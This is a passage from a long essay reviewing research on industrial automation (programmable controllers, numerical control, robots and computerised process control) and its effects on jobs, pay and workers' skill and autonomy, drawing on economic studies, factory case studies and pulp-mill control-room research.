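Two recessions and a surge in imports are more likely than controllers to have been the main causes of the loss of nearly six million jobs between 2000 and 2010, because PLCs were already thirty years old by then. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that competition from China eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing.

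The Office of Technology Assessment was less optimistic about particular places. It expected automation to have the worst effects in the states around the Great Lakes, where car and machinery plants were concentrated, and warned that towns dependent on one employer were the most vulnerable. The region did lose many factory jobs. But the office had chosen it partly because its car industry faced strong import competition, so the losses do not show that automation was the cause.

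### Why the whole decline cannot be put down to controllers

Between 1979 and 2024, American manufacturing employment fell by about a third while the Federal Reserve's index of manufacturing output roughly doubled. Factories therefore now use about a third as much labour per unit of output as they did in 1979. Automation does not necessarily account for all of this reduction.

One objection concerns how statisticians measure output. Susan Houseman argued in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018) that most of the strong growth in manufacturing output came from the computer and electronics industry. Output in the rest of manufacturing has grown much more slowly. When a new chip is twice as fast as the old one, official statistics count it as more output, even if the factory makes the same number of chips with the same workers. Measured labour per unit of output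 then falls even though the factory has automated nothing.

Plant closures can produce the same illusion. Suppose two factories each employ 100 people, and one makes 2,000 units a day while the other makes 1,000. Together they use 200 workers to make 3,000 units, or about 67 workers per thousand. If imports drive the less productive factory out of business, the remaining one uses 50 workers per thousand units. Labour per unit in the industry has fallen by a quarter and half the jobs have gone, though neither factory installed a new machine.

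Automation and trade also affect each other. Controllers may have saved some jobs by helping a company match foreign prices. The Office of Technology Assessment expected this in car plants, though it thought total employment in the industry might still fall. A foreign factory may also have won American orders partly because it had better controls, and national statistics would count the resulting American job losses as losses to trade.

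### Few layoffs, and fewer jobs for operatives

Mark (1987), in *Technological change and employment*, reviewed three decades of the Bureau's plant and industry studies and found that new technology had led to relatively few layoffs. Firms more often transferred people to other jobs. Many announced changes well in advance, retrained staff and timed new equipment to arrive during a period of growth. Telephone companies, for example, estimated their labour needs a year or two ahead and used temporary workers and overtime until enough permanent staff had left.

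This is good evidence about the people who already worked at those plants, though the Bureau mostly visited leading firms, which may have treated workers better than average. It is weaker evidence about the number of jobs. If a tenth of a department's workers leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, the department shrinks by 19 per cent in two years without any layoffs, and the people who lose out are those who would otherwise have found work there.

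The occupational figures in Mark are consistent with such losses. American employment rose by 33 per cent between 1972 and 1986, but the number of operatives outside transport, most of them machine operators, fell by 14 per cent, from 10.4 to 8.9 million. The number of craft workers rose by 23 per cent, and that of professional and technical workers by 61 per cent. The recession of 1981–82 explains part of the fall among operatives, and Mark thought some of those jobs had already come back by 1986. The government changed its occupational categories in 1983, so the figures for 1972 and 1986 are not strictly comparable.

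Changes of category are a constant difficulty in tracking industrial electricians or control technicians. Most American electricians work in construction, and only about 7 per cent now work in manufacturing. As in the plant surveys, an electrician also stays in the same category whether the firm adds programming to the job or takes it away.

The United States has only about 15,000 electro-mechanical and mechatronics technicians, the occupation whose name best fits work on controllers. They build and maintain equipment that combines machinery, electronics and software. Most of the work that PLCs created must therefore be done by people with older job titles, such as engineers, electricians and mechanics.

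One of those groups, industrial machinery mechanics, grew from about 260,000 workers in 2006 to more than 400,000 in 2023, while total manufacturing employment fell. This matches the 1984 report's prediction that mechanics, repairers and installers might become a larger share of the workforce as operatives became a smaller one. Complex equipment needs more repair per machine, but the increase may also include workers whom employers used to list under other titles.

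### Kunst on the pay of craft workers

Relative pay can reveal changes in demand that are not visible in occupational titles. The economist David Kunst used wage records going back to the 1950s to compare craft workers in manufacturing with other production workers. In a column that Naked Capitalism reprinted, he reports that the average pay advantage of craft workers in 86 countries fell from about 37 percentage points in the 1950s to 9 in the 2000s. It fell in rich, middle-income and poor countries.

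The number of craft workers fell along with their pay. In 44 countries with suitable records, there were 4.9 craft workers for every other production worker around 1974 and 1.4 around 2009. The fall in both pay and employment suggests weaker demand for craft skills from employers. If pay had dropped because too many people were learning crafts, craft employment should have risen.

Kunst also found that craft workers lost more ground where manufacturers used more capital equipment per worker. Other production workers' pay did not rise relative to pay outside manufacturing. Kunst infers that these workers had not acquired skills like those the craft workers were losing, and that any skilled new tasks (the source of "reinstatement" in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model) had mostly gone to white-collar staff.

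This evidence supports Braverman's account of production work better than Adler's. It is weaker evidence about the effects of controllers, because Kunst measured capital equipment of every kind. Two of his examples are loom fixers and machine compositors, who set type for printing, and neither job resembles that of an electrician at a transfer line. Many craft workers in poor countries also worked in small workshops, where one person did most steps of production. When factories with a finer division of labour replace these workshops, demand for craft skill falls even if the factories are barely automated.

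A study of an earlier period suggests how large that difference can be. In *Deskilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode used an 1899 US government survey that compared hand and machine methods of making the same goods. They found that steam and other powered machinery caused deskilling but explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the total.

Less skilled jobs disappeared as well as skilled ones. In *Premature Deindustrialization through the Lens of Occupations*, Kunst (2020) found that when manufacturing began to shrink in countries that were still fairly poor, the jobs lost were among the least skilled.

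### Estimates for robots and other automation

To separate the effects of automation from those of trade and demand, economists look for differences in exposure to automation that firms and regions did not choose. No study of this kind isolates the effect of PLCs. The best ones cover robots, industrial equipment in general and computerised machine tools.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how quickly the same industries were installing robots in Europe. A local slump in America could not have caused European factories to buy robots, so this method avoids much of the selection problem in the plant surveys. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points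 and wages by 0.42 per cent, or about 3.3 jobs lost nationally per robot. The loss in the area that received the robot was about twice as large, because some of the benefit of cheaper goods went to workers elsewhere.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied a similar method to Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) and found no fall in total employment between 1994 and 2014. Areas with more robots lost manufacturing jobs, about two per robot in an early version of the study, but gained as many in services. Workers already employed at automating firms were more likely to stay there, often in new and better tasks. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer openings in factories, as one would expect when firms shrink by not replacing workers who leave.

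Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, so the amount of automation cannot explain the difference between the two results. German firms more often negotiate changes with unions and works councils, which makes it easier to retrain a worker than to dismiss one. Germany's exporters were also winning foreign customers in those years. The studies do not establish how much each factor contributed.

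Comparisons between companies usually give the most favourable results for jobs. *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, follows French manufacturers from 1994 to 2015. A plant that increased its automation by 10 per cent later employed nearly 3 per cent more people, including unskilled industrial workers. Its prices fell slightly and its sales rose. Across whole industries, however, Aghion and colleagues found a clear gain in jobs only where firms faced international competition. In those industries, many of the workers who lost out when a French plant took orders from a rival would have been abroad, and so not counted in French statistics.

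Another French study, *Competing with Robots* (2020) by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, directly measured the job losses at rival firms. Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. These firms hired more people after adopting robots. Their competitors cut more jobs than they added, so total employment in the affected industries fell, as in the example of the two competing factories.

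Even a growing firm may lose some of its existing workers. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2025), James Bessen and colleagues followed individual workers in the Netherlands. They compared workers at firms whose spending on automation suddenly jumped with workers at similar firms that automated some years later. Workers at the firms that automated first became more likely to leave and then spent more days out of work. Over five years they lost nearly a tenth of one year's earnings on average, and older workers lost the most. Hourly pay hardly changed, so the loss came from time without a job. It was much smaller than the usual loss from a mass layoff.

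These positive and negative results conflict less than they appear to. The French plants that automated could hire while their rivals shrank, and the German regions could keep total employment steady while factories offered fewer openings to young people. The studies also cover different technologies. A welding robot takes over a person's task, whereas much of the equipment in the French plant study may have been faster versions of machines the plants already had. For production workers, replacing a relay panel with a PLC is more like getting a faster machine, so the American robot estimate probably overstates their losses from PLCs. It can't be used to estimate the effect on electricians.

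The technology closest to the PLC in this research is the machine tool with a built-in computer. Leah Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith studied its spread since the 1970s in *Automation After the Assembly Line* (2022). Computer control suited some kinds of tool better than others, so they measured each industry's exposure by its earlier mix of lathes, presses and grinders. More exposed industries invested more and became more productive, and their total employment rose. But production workers with less education lost jobs while college graduates gained them. Unionised jobs grew most, which is evidence against the idea that machines simply weakened organised labour.

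## Factory case studies: electricians, machinists and production workers

Employment records do not distinguish an electrician who programs controllers from one who only replaces their modules, so researchers had to visit plants and ask. The main American studies date from the 1980s, when manufacturers were often installing robots, numerically controlled (NC) machine tools and PLCs together.

### A car plant that closed for a year

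General Motors built Cadillacs and other large cars at Linden, New Jersey, until 1985. It then shut the plant for more than a year, fitted it with robots and other new equipment, and reopened it with fewer workers to make small cars. The sociologist Ruth Milkman followed the workforce through surveys, focus groups and interviews in *Farewell to the Factory* (1997). In a 1991 article, she and Cydney Pullman concluded that the changeover had upgraded the skilled trades and deskilled production workers, which is polarisation within a single factory.

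The tradespeople gained because the plant had more machines to maintain, and the machines were more complex and more valuable. According to the summary of the book in Rachleff's *"Adieu" or "Au Revoir"?* (1998), they grew in number and got more interesting assignments. Rachleff calls production work "little different" from before, which is milder than the 1991 verdict. The two descriptions may not differ much, because Linden's assembly jobs had been routine for decades and production workers had little skill left to lose.

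Few production workers could have moved into the better jobs in the skilled trades. According to *Notes on Prisoners of Prosperity*, Knowt's study notes on the book, Linden had 4,343 production workers and 376 skilled tradespeople in 1985. If those figures are right, the trades made up 8 per cent of the hourly workforce. Even doubling the number of tradespeople would have created fewer than 400 jobs, whereas almost 1,000 production workers took a cash buyout and left. About 3,000 turned it down and went back to work.

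One of those who left, whom Milkman calls Edward Salerno, had been an assembler at Linden for eight years. When he heard that GM would modernise the plant, he enrolled on an electronics course in the hope of repairing the new robots. GM paid for the course under an agreement with the union but would take him back only as a production worker, so he accepted about $30,000, roughly a year's pay, and resigned. Fred Lawton, who stayed, had earned an accounting degree at night. Managers told him that hourly workers had to serve as foremen before they could move to the office.

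These two careers illustrate how a plant can gain skilled work without its production workers getting any of it, if the firm recruits separately for skilled and production jobs. Two careers are too few to establish how often this happened.

GM had also promised production workers more say. It gave them two weeks of training and buttons to stop the line, and told them to correct faults on the spot. Susan Roberts, an assembler, sometimes stopped the line for fifteen or twenty seconds to replace a broken clip. The equipment let workers use their judgement in this way, but supervisors discouraged it by running over to ask why the line was down, and many of her colleagues went back to noting faults for somebody else to fix.

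The new cars, robots, management programme and smaller workforce arrived together, so the Linden study cannot separate their effects. Its findings about repair probably apply to PLCs, because the robots in a body shop need controllers to coordinate them with clamps and conveyors. Its findings about morale are less informative about the effects of any machine. Most of the workers Milkman interviewed hated how supervisors treated them more than they hated the monotony, and that grievance existed long before the robots arrived.

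### Ten workplaces in 1983

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the congressional agency that made the 1984 employment forecast, also sent researchers into factories. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* reports on three large companies and seven small machine shops. Two researchers spent three to eight days at each large company and up to a day at each shop. They looked at six technologies: NC, flexible manufacturing systems (groups of NC machines under one computer), robots, computer-aided design, automated materials handling, and management information systems. PLCs were not on the list, though much of the equipment would have contained them.

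| Site | Main technology | People interviewed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven machine shops in Connecticut | NC | 35, including 15 machinists and operators | Owners could run the shops with less skilled workers; skilled machinists disliked NC unless they did some programming |
| Maker of farm equipment | Flexible manufacturing system, automated handling, information system | Managers, and 18 workers through the union | Electricians found the work exciting; operators were bored and under pressure by turns |
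| Aircraft maker | Computer-aided design and NC | 14 managers, 4 supervisors, 6 engineers and technicians, 38 shop-floor workers | NC operators still controlled cutting speeds but lost much of the planning |
| Car assembly plant | Spot-welding robots | 19 production workers, 3 welder repairmen, supervisors and union officials | Repair work became broader; production workers lost control of their pace |

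OTA chose firms that were advanced users of the equipment. Unions chose most of the workers who were interviewed at the farm-equipment and aircraft companies, and at the aircraft company a manager sat in on the interviews with other managers. The agency acknowledged that its sample was not random.

Maintenance workers gave similar accounts in different industries. At the farm-equipment company, most of the electricians thought finding a fault took more skill than before but fixing it was often easier, especially when that meant changing a circuit board. Braverman had predicted the easier repairs but not the harder diagnosis. One electrician called the technology "scary as hell, but I love it". Electricians and mechanics also had to work together more, because a fault could lie in either's equipment. Many maintenance workers felt they had too little training for this, and they were under pressure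 to work quickly because one failed machine could stop a whole system.

At the car plant, welder repairmen maintained electrical, hydraulic and robotic equipment and programmed the robots. Separate trades had previously done some of this work. The company's director of manufacturing engineering saw the broader job as a way to raise productivity by merging job classifications. The job could be interesting for welder repairmen but leave less work for electricians or pipefitters. OTA spoke to only three of the repairmen, though their supervisors and union representatives also described the work.

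Operators more often lost discretion. The farm-equipment company had designed its flexible manufacturing system to run with as little human help as possible, but operators still had to step in at times they could not choose. Breakdowns also lowered the pay of workers on incentive rates, who earned about 130 per cent of the base rate while production ran well but 100 per cent during a stoppage, nearly a quarter less.

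The aircraft company used an electronic system to monitor 66 NC machines, and managers could follow each machinist's performance more closely than before. Myatt (1987), in *Inside the New Automation*, an article for a socialist magazine, treated this kind of monitoring as the real novelty of the decade. Linking a computer-controlled lathe to a central computer does not change the part it cuts, but it lets managers watch the operator minute by minute. Myatt also expected such systems to take over much of the foreman's job. OTA saw an early version of this at the farm-equipment company, where supervisors had less choice over schedules and staff once senior managers could track every part.

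### Buffer stocks and the pace of work

The car plant had spent $60 million on retooling in 1980, and the area OTA studied had 64 robots. The robots relieved workers of heavy hand-welding in a shower of sparks, but many of the remaining production workers thought their jobs had become worse, mainly because they could no longer vary their pace.

Before the change, some of them had built subassemblies, such as parts of the car's sides, away from the moving line. People wanted these jobs because they could build up a small stock of finished parts, which car workers call a bank, and then slow down for a while. The company's engineers arranged the new subassembly stations so that each fed the next, with little room for parts between them. Managers kept even fewer parts there than the space allowed, because they believed this made the flow steadier and improved quality.

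If a line uses 60 parts an hour, a worker with a bank of 30 can stop for half an hour before anyone downstream runs out. With a bank of three, the worker can stop for only three minutes. OTA found that workers on the new system could not work faster or slower than the others for more than several minutes.

When banks are small, a breakdown at one station is also more likely to stop the others. Suppose a line has ten stations, each out of action 2 per cent of the time. If the banks are large enough to cover every stoppage, the line produces for about 98 per cent of the shift. With no banks, one stopped station stops all ten, and the line runs for only about 82 per cent of the shift (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times). To average 60 cars an hour, the line with banks has to run at about 61 and the line without them at about 73. Workers on the line without banks therefore stand idle for nearly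 a fifth of the shift and have to work faster for the rest.

OTA observed something close to this. Robot breakdowns produced stop-and-go work, and managers ran the welding lines faster to keep up with the rest of the plant. Both lines in the example have the same robots, so the difference between them comes from the banks of parts. Reliability also matters. If each station were down only 0.2 per cent of the time, even the line without banks would run for 98 per cent of the shift. The company could have installed its robots and kept larger banks, though this would have taken more floor space and tied up more money in parts. It could also have removed the banks without buying any robots.

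### Noble's history of numerical control

In the Connecticut shops, the question was instead whether machinists or programmers should plan the work. Owners of the small shops told OTA they had bought NC partly because skilled machinists were scarce and partly to gain more control over the shop. One complained that skilled men would refuse to work nights or Saturdays, and said NC had made him less dependent on them. GM's engineers left no such statement about electricians when they ordered the first PLCs.

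Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, asked why engineers had automated machine tools this way when they had an alternative. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric, the machine-tool builder Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed "record-playback". A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded every movement on magnetic tape, so the program still came from the machinist's skill. Playing back the tape then produced identical parts.

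NC replaced the recording with a program. A programmer turned the engineer's drawing into a mathematical description of the part, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and broke the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and subcontracted most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's engineers demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Few of them had machining experience, and they badly underestimated how hard it would be to put a machinist's knowledge on tape.

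Few manufacturers wanted numerical control (NC), and by 1953 only one machine-tool builder had put its own money into it. The Air Force then created a market. In 1955, when only one complete NC machine existed, it changed the specification for its stockpile of machine tools to NC. It later paid for more than 100 NC machines in aircraft suppliers' factories and paid the suppliers to learn how to use them. It spent at least $62 million on NC between 1949 and 1959. Machine-tool builders therefore had a strong incentive to meet the Air Force's performance demands and little incentive to make a cheap machine for small workshops.

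The programming language had the same origin. The Air Force wanted one that could steer a tool along five axes at once, and it backed APT, which an MIT engineer had designed. APT was powerful, but it needed a large computer and highly trained programmers. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, and their staff resisted switching to APT. Senior managers overruled them for the sake of Air Force contracts. Noble argues that making APT the standard held back simpler languages for a decade and kept NC out of reach of small firms.

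Noble also saw a motive in the struggle between managers and machinists. General Electric had its largest strike in 1946. According to a teaching outline of *Social Choice in Machine Design*, managers saw record-playback's continued need for a machinist to make the recording as a defect, and preferred a system that moved control of production off the shop floor.

The evidence about money is stronger than the evidence about this motive. The Air Force had a technical reason to prefer NC, because a recording can contain only movements a machinist can make, and the wing panels of a new fighter needed cuts that were extremely difficult to make by hand. That does not explain why record-playback disappeared from ordinary workshops, where the parts were simpler and one management consultant had welcomed it as a breakthrough, but the subsidy might. Builders with a guaranteed market in aircraft plants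 had little reason to develop a rival product for poorer customers, whatever they thought of machinists.

In Noble's view, managers' power and beliefs shape a technology when they choose it, and conflict on the shop floor then shapes how people use it, often with results the designers did not expect.

### Who may write and edit the program

From the mid-1970s, manufacturers fitted machine tools with their own computers. An operator could then correct a program at the machine, or even write it there, if the firm allowed it. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the head of a Michigan machine-tool company, objected that Noble's account did not fit most users of NC. He cited a machine-tool builders' association's estimate that about 90 per cent of NC machines were in job shops, which make small batches to order and are mostly tiny firms. He said he had never seen a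 shop adopt NC successfully without an experienced machinist in charge of it.

The journalist James Fallows replied that small firms were not the main users of NC equipment, since a 1983 inventory showed that plants with more than 100 employees owned 60 per cent of it. He conceded that small firms' share was growing and that Kuttner's description might become more typical. The dispute was about who programmed the machines, which the inventory did not record.

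Maryellen Kelley compared case studies from several countries in 1986 and found neither general deskilling nor general upgrading among machinists. Differences in equipment, labour relations and how each plant had previously organised work all seemed to matter, as did unexpected trouble with the new machines. Kelley sorted managers' approaches into three policies. One is Frederick Taylor's scientific management. The other two involve workers, but one centres the design on the technology and the other on the worker.

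Case studies could not show how common each policy was, so Kelley next surveyed production managers at a random sample of American plants in 21 industries. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) uses the survey to compare workplaces that let blue-collar machinists program with workplaces that did not. Machinists had the most opportunity to program in small plants owned by small firms, even after Kelley controlled for technical and economic conditions. The type of machine and the product's market did not by themselves explain which workplaces let machinists program.

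This partly supports Kuttner, though it does not mean that every small shop let machinists program. Six of OTA's seven shops had fewer than 80 employees, and their owners had mostly moved planning to specialists. OTA had picked shops with unusually many NC machines for their size, so they probably had enough programming to keep a specialist busy. Even so, some had begun to involve operators in small ways, such as letting them edit programs or spend time in the programming department. OTA thought that shops that excluded their machinists could guarantee a minimum standard of quality but might lose the skill needed to exceed it.

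Adler and Bryan Borys answered the deskilling account in a 1989 review of research on numerical control (NC). Adler's *Electronics and Value* (2003), a contribution to an online debate among Marxist economists, summarizes the main objections. Adler argued that much machining before NC took little skill, and that machinists could control access to the work partly because their unions were strong. He also argued that many operators help to edit programs, and that any account of NC's effect on skill should include the programmers. He added that he had never found good figures on the overall trend in machining.

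The first objection applies most strongly to Noble and Braverman, because both compare NC with the all-round machinist. A worker who had spent years repeating a few cuts on a machine someone else had set up had far less to lose. Counting the programmers is reasonable if the question is how much skill a firm needs, but programming jobs help machinists only if the firm gives them those jobs.

### From machine tools to PLCs

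Kelley found that firms choose who does the programming, and this should also be true of PLCs. Noble's history applies less well, because PLCs replaced a different kind of work. Machinists had planned their own cuts until NC moved that planning to an office. Electricians already worked from engineers' drawings, so they lost wiring work to the PLC rather than planning.

Electricians also started from a better position than machinists. To write a program in APT, a machinist had to learn a new language and get access to a large computer. Electricians could already read ladder logic, and from 1969 the Modicon 084 allowed them to change a rung on the factory floor, several years before machine tools offered anything similar. Because stopped lines were so expensive, managers had a strong reason to let the electrician on shift make the change, despite the risk of undocumented alterations.

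These advantages made it easier for electricians to do the programming, but none of the case studies counted how many did. GM's *tech learning university*, an undated company page, describes separate training for electricians and engineers. More than 300 GM electricians have been through an apprentice programme that includes sessions in a robotics laboratory, while engineers have their own Controls Engineer College. That would fit a division of work in which electricians keep the robots running and engineers design the controls, but a list of courses is weak evidence of who changes a program when a line stops at night.

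The welder repairmen at OTA's car plant are a better example of what skilled trades could do. At the time, a technician usually programmed a spot-welding robot by moving its arm to each weld and storing the position. This method is much like record-playback, and here the company was happy to let blue-collar workers use it. Managers evidently did not always object to shop-floor programming. They may have found it easier to accept from a small group of repairmen than from the operators whose output they wanted to control.

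In the 1980s, engineers at the University of Manchester tried to revive the idea for machining with software that would let an operator program a flexible manufacturing system by making the first batch of parts. Sceptics told OTA that the operator would have nothing more to do after that batch unless the parts changed often. The same limit applies to PLCs. When a transfer line runs one program for years, permission to edit it adds little to an electrician's work.

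### Workers who had already left

Interviews inside a plant are a good way to uncover mechanisms, such as how small banks of parts take away workers' control of the pace. A single machine shop that lets operators edit programs proves that the technology permits it. Neither kind of finding shows how common a mechanism or practice is, especially when researchers go to the most automated firms. Kelley's survey does show this, but it relied on production managers' reports on their own plants.

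Interviewers also meet only the workers who are still at the firm. Adler and Borys point out that a firm is more likely to replace a worker whose job has become simpler than one whose job has become more demanding. Suppose new equipment makes 50 jobs more demanding and 50 simpler, and the firm keeps 40 workers from the first group but only 20 from the second. A researcher who interviews those 60 will find that two-thirds now do more skilled work, although the equipment raised the skill required in only half of the jobs.

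A national study that Eva Mueller and colleagues published in 1969 may have this flaw. It covered 2,662 jobs and found that new machines had raised both skill and influence. That finding rests on only 228 people, who had kept the same job for five years and seen its machinery change. The 228 did not include workers who had moved or lost their jobs after a machine arrived.

Milkman avoided part of this problem at Linden by following people who took the buyout as well as those who stayed. Over five years, almost all of the leavers she could still reach said they would make the same decision again, though most were earning less. The few with regrets were disproportionately African American, and they had fared worse than white workers at finding other jobs. The leavers were mostly in their thirties and lived in an area with low unemployment, so they had better prospects than many displaced factory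 workers. Milkman lost touch with some of them, and thought these might be the ones in the most serious trouble.

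## Control-room studies and accident reports: what happened to operators' skill

In refineries, chemical works and pulp mills, which employ few machinists or assemblers, the job that changed most was the process operator's. Operators once walked among the vessels and pipes, turning valves and reading gauges, but now spend most of a shift in front of screens. Sociologists first asked operators how they felt about the work, and later researchers examined what they needed to know. Accident investigators can also find out whether operators managed to take over when the automatic system could no longer control the process.

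### Blauner and Gallie

Robert Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) compared four American industries. Printers, who still practised a craft, had the most control over their work. Textile workers who minded machines had less, and car workers on assembly lines had the least. The trend reversed in chemical plants, where operators set their own pace, moved around the site, worked in teams and looked after a whole process instead of repeating one task. Blauner concluded that continuous-process work restored some of the autonomy that the assembly line had taken away.

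Much of his evidence came from a 1947 survey of factory workers, and he added interviews at a chemical company in California. So the operators he described worked with dials and separate controllers, well before the first distributed control systems.

Duncan Gallie tested the claim that technology shaped workers' attitudes in *In Search of the New Working Class* (1978) by comparing four refineries owned by the same oil company, two in Britain and two in France. Most of the British workers accepted their managers' authority, while the French were far more hostile. If the claim were right, attitudes should have been much the same in both countries. Gallie traced the difference to the way managers and unions dealt with each other. French managers made more decisions on their own, including part of each worker's pay, whereas British shop stewards negotiated over such decisions. The most common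 attitude towards the work itself was indifference in both countries.

The owner and the equipment hardly differed, so this is strong evidence that continuous-process technology does not by itself make workers content. It is much weaker evidence about skill, because an operator can resent management and still know a distillation column thoroughly.

### Zuboff's pulp mills

Shoshana Zuboff of the Harvard Business School looked at knowledge more directly. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) is based on her studies in the 1980s of several offices and of American pulp mills that were moving their operators into computerised control rooms.

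The whole pulp and paper industry was making the same change. Uronen (1981), in *Integrated Computer Systems in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, surveyed companies in 17 countries. The 39 that replied had 831 process-control systems, and Uronen estimated the world total at roughly 2,600. Uronen expected colour screens to gradually replace the recorders and indicators of the older control rooms. Many of the industry's first computer projects, in the early 1960s, had failed. Uronen blamed unreliable machines, missing instruments, a shortage of trained staff, and reluctance among managers and operators.

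Zuboff's operators had known the process through their senses. They felt and smelled the pulp, and one man had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire. People learn such things by doing the work, and find them easier to demonstrate than to explain. In the control room, the operators had only numbers. *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones's systematic reading of Zuboff's book, collects their reactions. Workers repeatedly spoke of losing control and feeling vulnerable, and they mistrusted the readings. One thought the computer made the job easier but also more complicated: "You have to know how to read it and what it means."

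Zuboff called this ability "intellective skill" and divided it into abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. If pulp leaves the bleaching stage too dark, an operator on the floor might recognise the cause from the feel of the pulp, while an operator at a screen has to compare the chlorine flow, the temperature and readings from the previous stage, think of a cause that would explain them all, and then check it. Zuboff thought that with enough practice this too becomes second nature.

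Zuboff described operators working out the state of a mill from dozens of readings. This is a different task from reading a single dial, which is, as Braverman had said, no harder than telling the time. Whether a particular operator got to do the work Zuboff described depended on the managers.

Zuboff distinguished between automating, in which a firm uses a computer to replace people's work, and "informating", in which the computer also records the process as data that people can learn from. A firm cannot informate without automating first, but it can automate and leave the data unused. Managers had two reasons to leave it unused. They could often justify new equipment to their superiors only as a way to save labour, which left no money for teaching operators to analyse data. They also worried that operators who understood the data might come to know more than managers did, which would threaten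 managers' position. One manager feared that the organisation would "fall apart" if managers gave up control. A worker thought management was afraid to let operators learn too much about the system.

The result could be a vicious circle in which managers limited what operators could decide, operators lost interest, and managers then saw little reason to trust them with more. Zuboff attributed disappointing performance at the screens mostly to operators not exploring the data or experimenting with it. Managers could also use the same data to watch their workers, as they did at the aircraft company OTA described.

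Zuboff's is the most detailed account of what operators lost and what they had to learn. But she saw the mills midway through the change, when anxiety was probably highest, and she did not test whether operators had become better or worse at diagnosing faults. Few others have checked her findings. Burton-Jones found 186 articles citing her book in nine leading information systems journals, and 153 of them mentioned it only in passing.

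### Job redesign at Hunsfos, and two Swedish mills

The Hunsfos mill in Norway had tried giving operators more information and authority twenty years before Zuboff's book came out. *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control* (Engelstad, 1969) describes the experiment, which ran in the mill's chemical pulp department from 1964 to 1967. Norway's employers' federation and its trade union council jointly sponsored it. The department did not get a new control computer, so the experiment is evidence about job design rather than technology.

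Each operator at Hunsfos had one job, such as boiling the wood chips, screening the pulp or bleaching it. A batch spent sixteen hours in the boiler, so one shift regularly finished what another had started, yet the men had little reason to share what they knew. One boilerman had long known that one of the four boilers was particularly good for a certain kind of wood, but had kept it to himself. Laboratory workers made test sheets to check the pulp's cleanliness about an hour after screening of a batch began. The screener could have used the sheets to correct the rest of the batch, but they went to the foreman, who was often out of his office.

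The researchers proposed that operators learn one another's jobs, elect a representative on each shift and have their own repairman. They also proposed telephones in every section and an information centre on the shop floor. Management and most of the workers agreed. From January 1966 the mill paid the operators a group bonus for pulp quality, whereas the existing production bonus had depended on the number of batches.

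| Measure | Before the changes or at the start | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly quality bonus (first half-year = 100) | 100 | 145 in the second half-year, 124 in the third and fourth |
| Contacts between operators, per shift | 26 in 1965 | 44 in 1967 |
| Operators' suggestions | About one a year, 1958–64 | 53 at meetings between March and August 1966 |
| Chlorine used per ton of pulp | – | 16 per cent less |
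| Pulp from each cubic metre of timber | – | 4 per cent more |

The boilermen also changed their methods. They had tended to overcook the pulp, which made the bleachers' job easier. Now they undercooked it and the bleachers bleached it harder. The main type of pulp became cleaner and stronger. Engelstad took this as a sign that operators had begun to work for the whole department's results, not only their own stage's.

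The quality figures overstate the experiment's effect. The mill received unusually bad timber in the first half-year, so part of the later rise was a recovery. The team measured success by the same bonus that rewarded it, and had no second department for comparison. When a questioner at the conference raised the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when researchers pay attention to them, Engelstad replied that the team had done nothing to avoid it and would rather make it permanent.

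Still, a bad start does not explain the 53 suggestions or the boilermen's new methods. These operators evidently knew, or could learn, much more than their old jobs required. Progress stopped in 1967, when managers turned to market problems and rebuilding the plant, and some operators were disappointed. Quality stayed higher than before the experiment, and in 1968 the company began running two paper machines without shift foremen.

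Weikert, Persson and colleagues interviewed 28 operators and ten other employees in key positions at a Swedish pulp mill that had installed computerised control (*Computerization of the Control Function in a Process Industry*, 1993). The researchers say that computerisation alters, among other things, operators' mental picture of the process, their means of controlling quality and their social surroundings at work. The interviews with the ten other employees provide some check on what the operators said about themselves. But the operators had helped to plan the change, so this mill was probably a favourable case, and interviews cannot show how well an operator would handle a fault.

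A more recent Swedish project took the move to screens further. Pulp mills usually have separate control rooms for the woodyard, the digester and the recovery boiler, but the forest company SCA planned to run its whole enlarged mill at Östrand from one room with eight workstations (*Large Pulp Mill Project Embraces Centralized Control*, Automation World, 2016). The mill was to make 900,000 tons of pulp a year, about 26 times the chemical pulp that Hunsfos made in 1964.

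Merging the rooms gives people who run interdependent stages the direct contact that the telephones at Hunsfos were meant to provide, but it also moves most of them further from the equipment. The supplier, ABB, planned to have operators practise on five simulators before and during start-up. ABB forecast gains in efficiency and productivity, but it was selling the system and made the forecast two years before the mill was due to open. The forecast did not cover what operators would know.

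### Bainbridge's ironies

Simulators are one answer to a problem that the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In her account, the designer regards operators as unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in running the plant. The designer also leaves operators whatever tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong.

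Taking over from automatic control requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when the plant is behaving abnormally and a better-than-average operator is needed.

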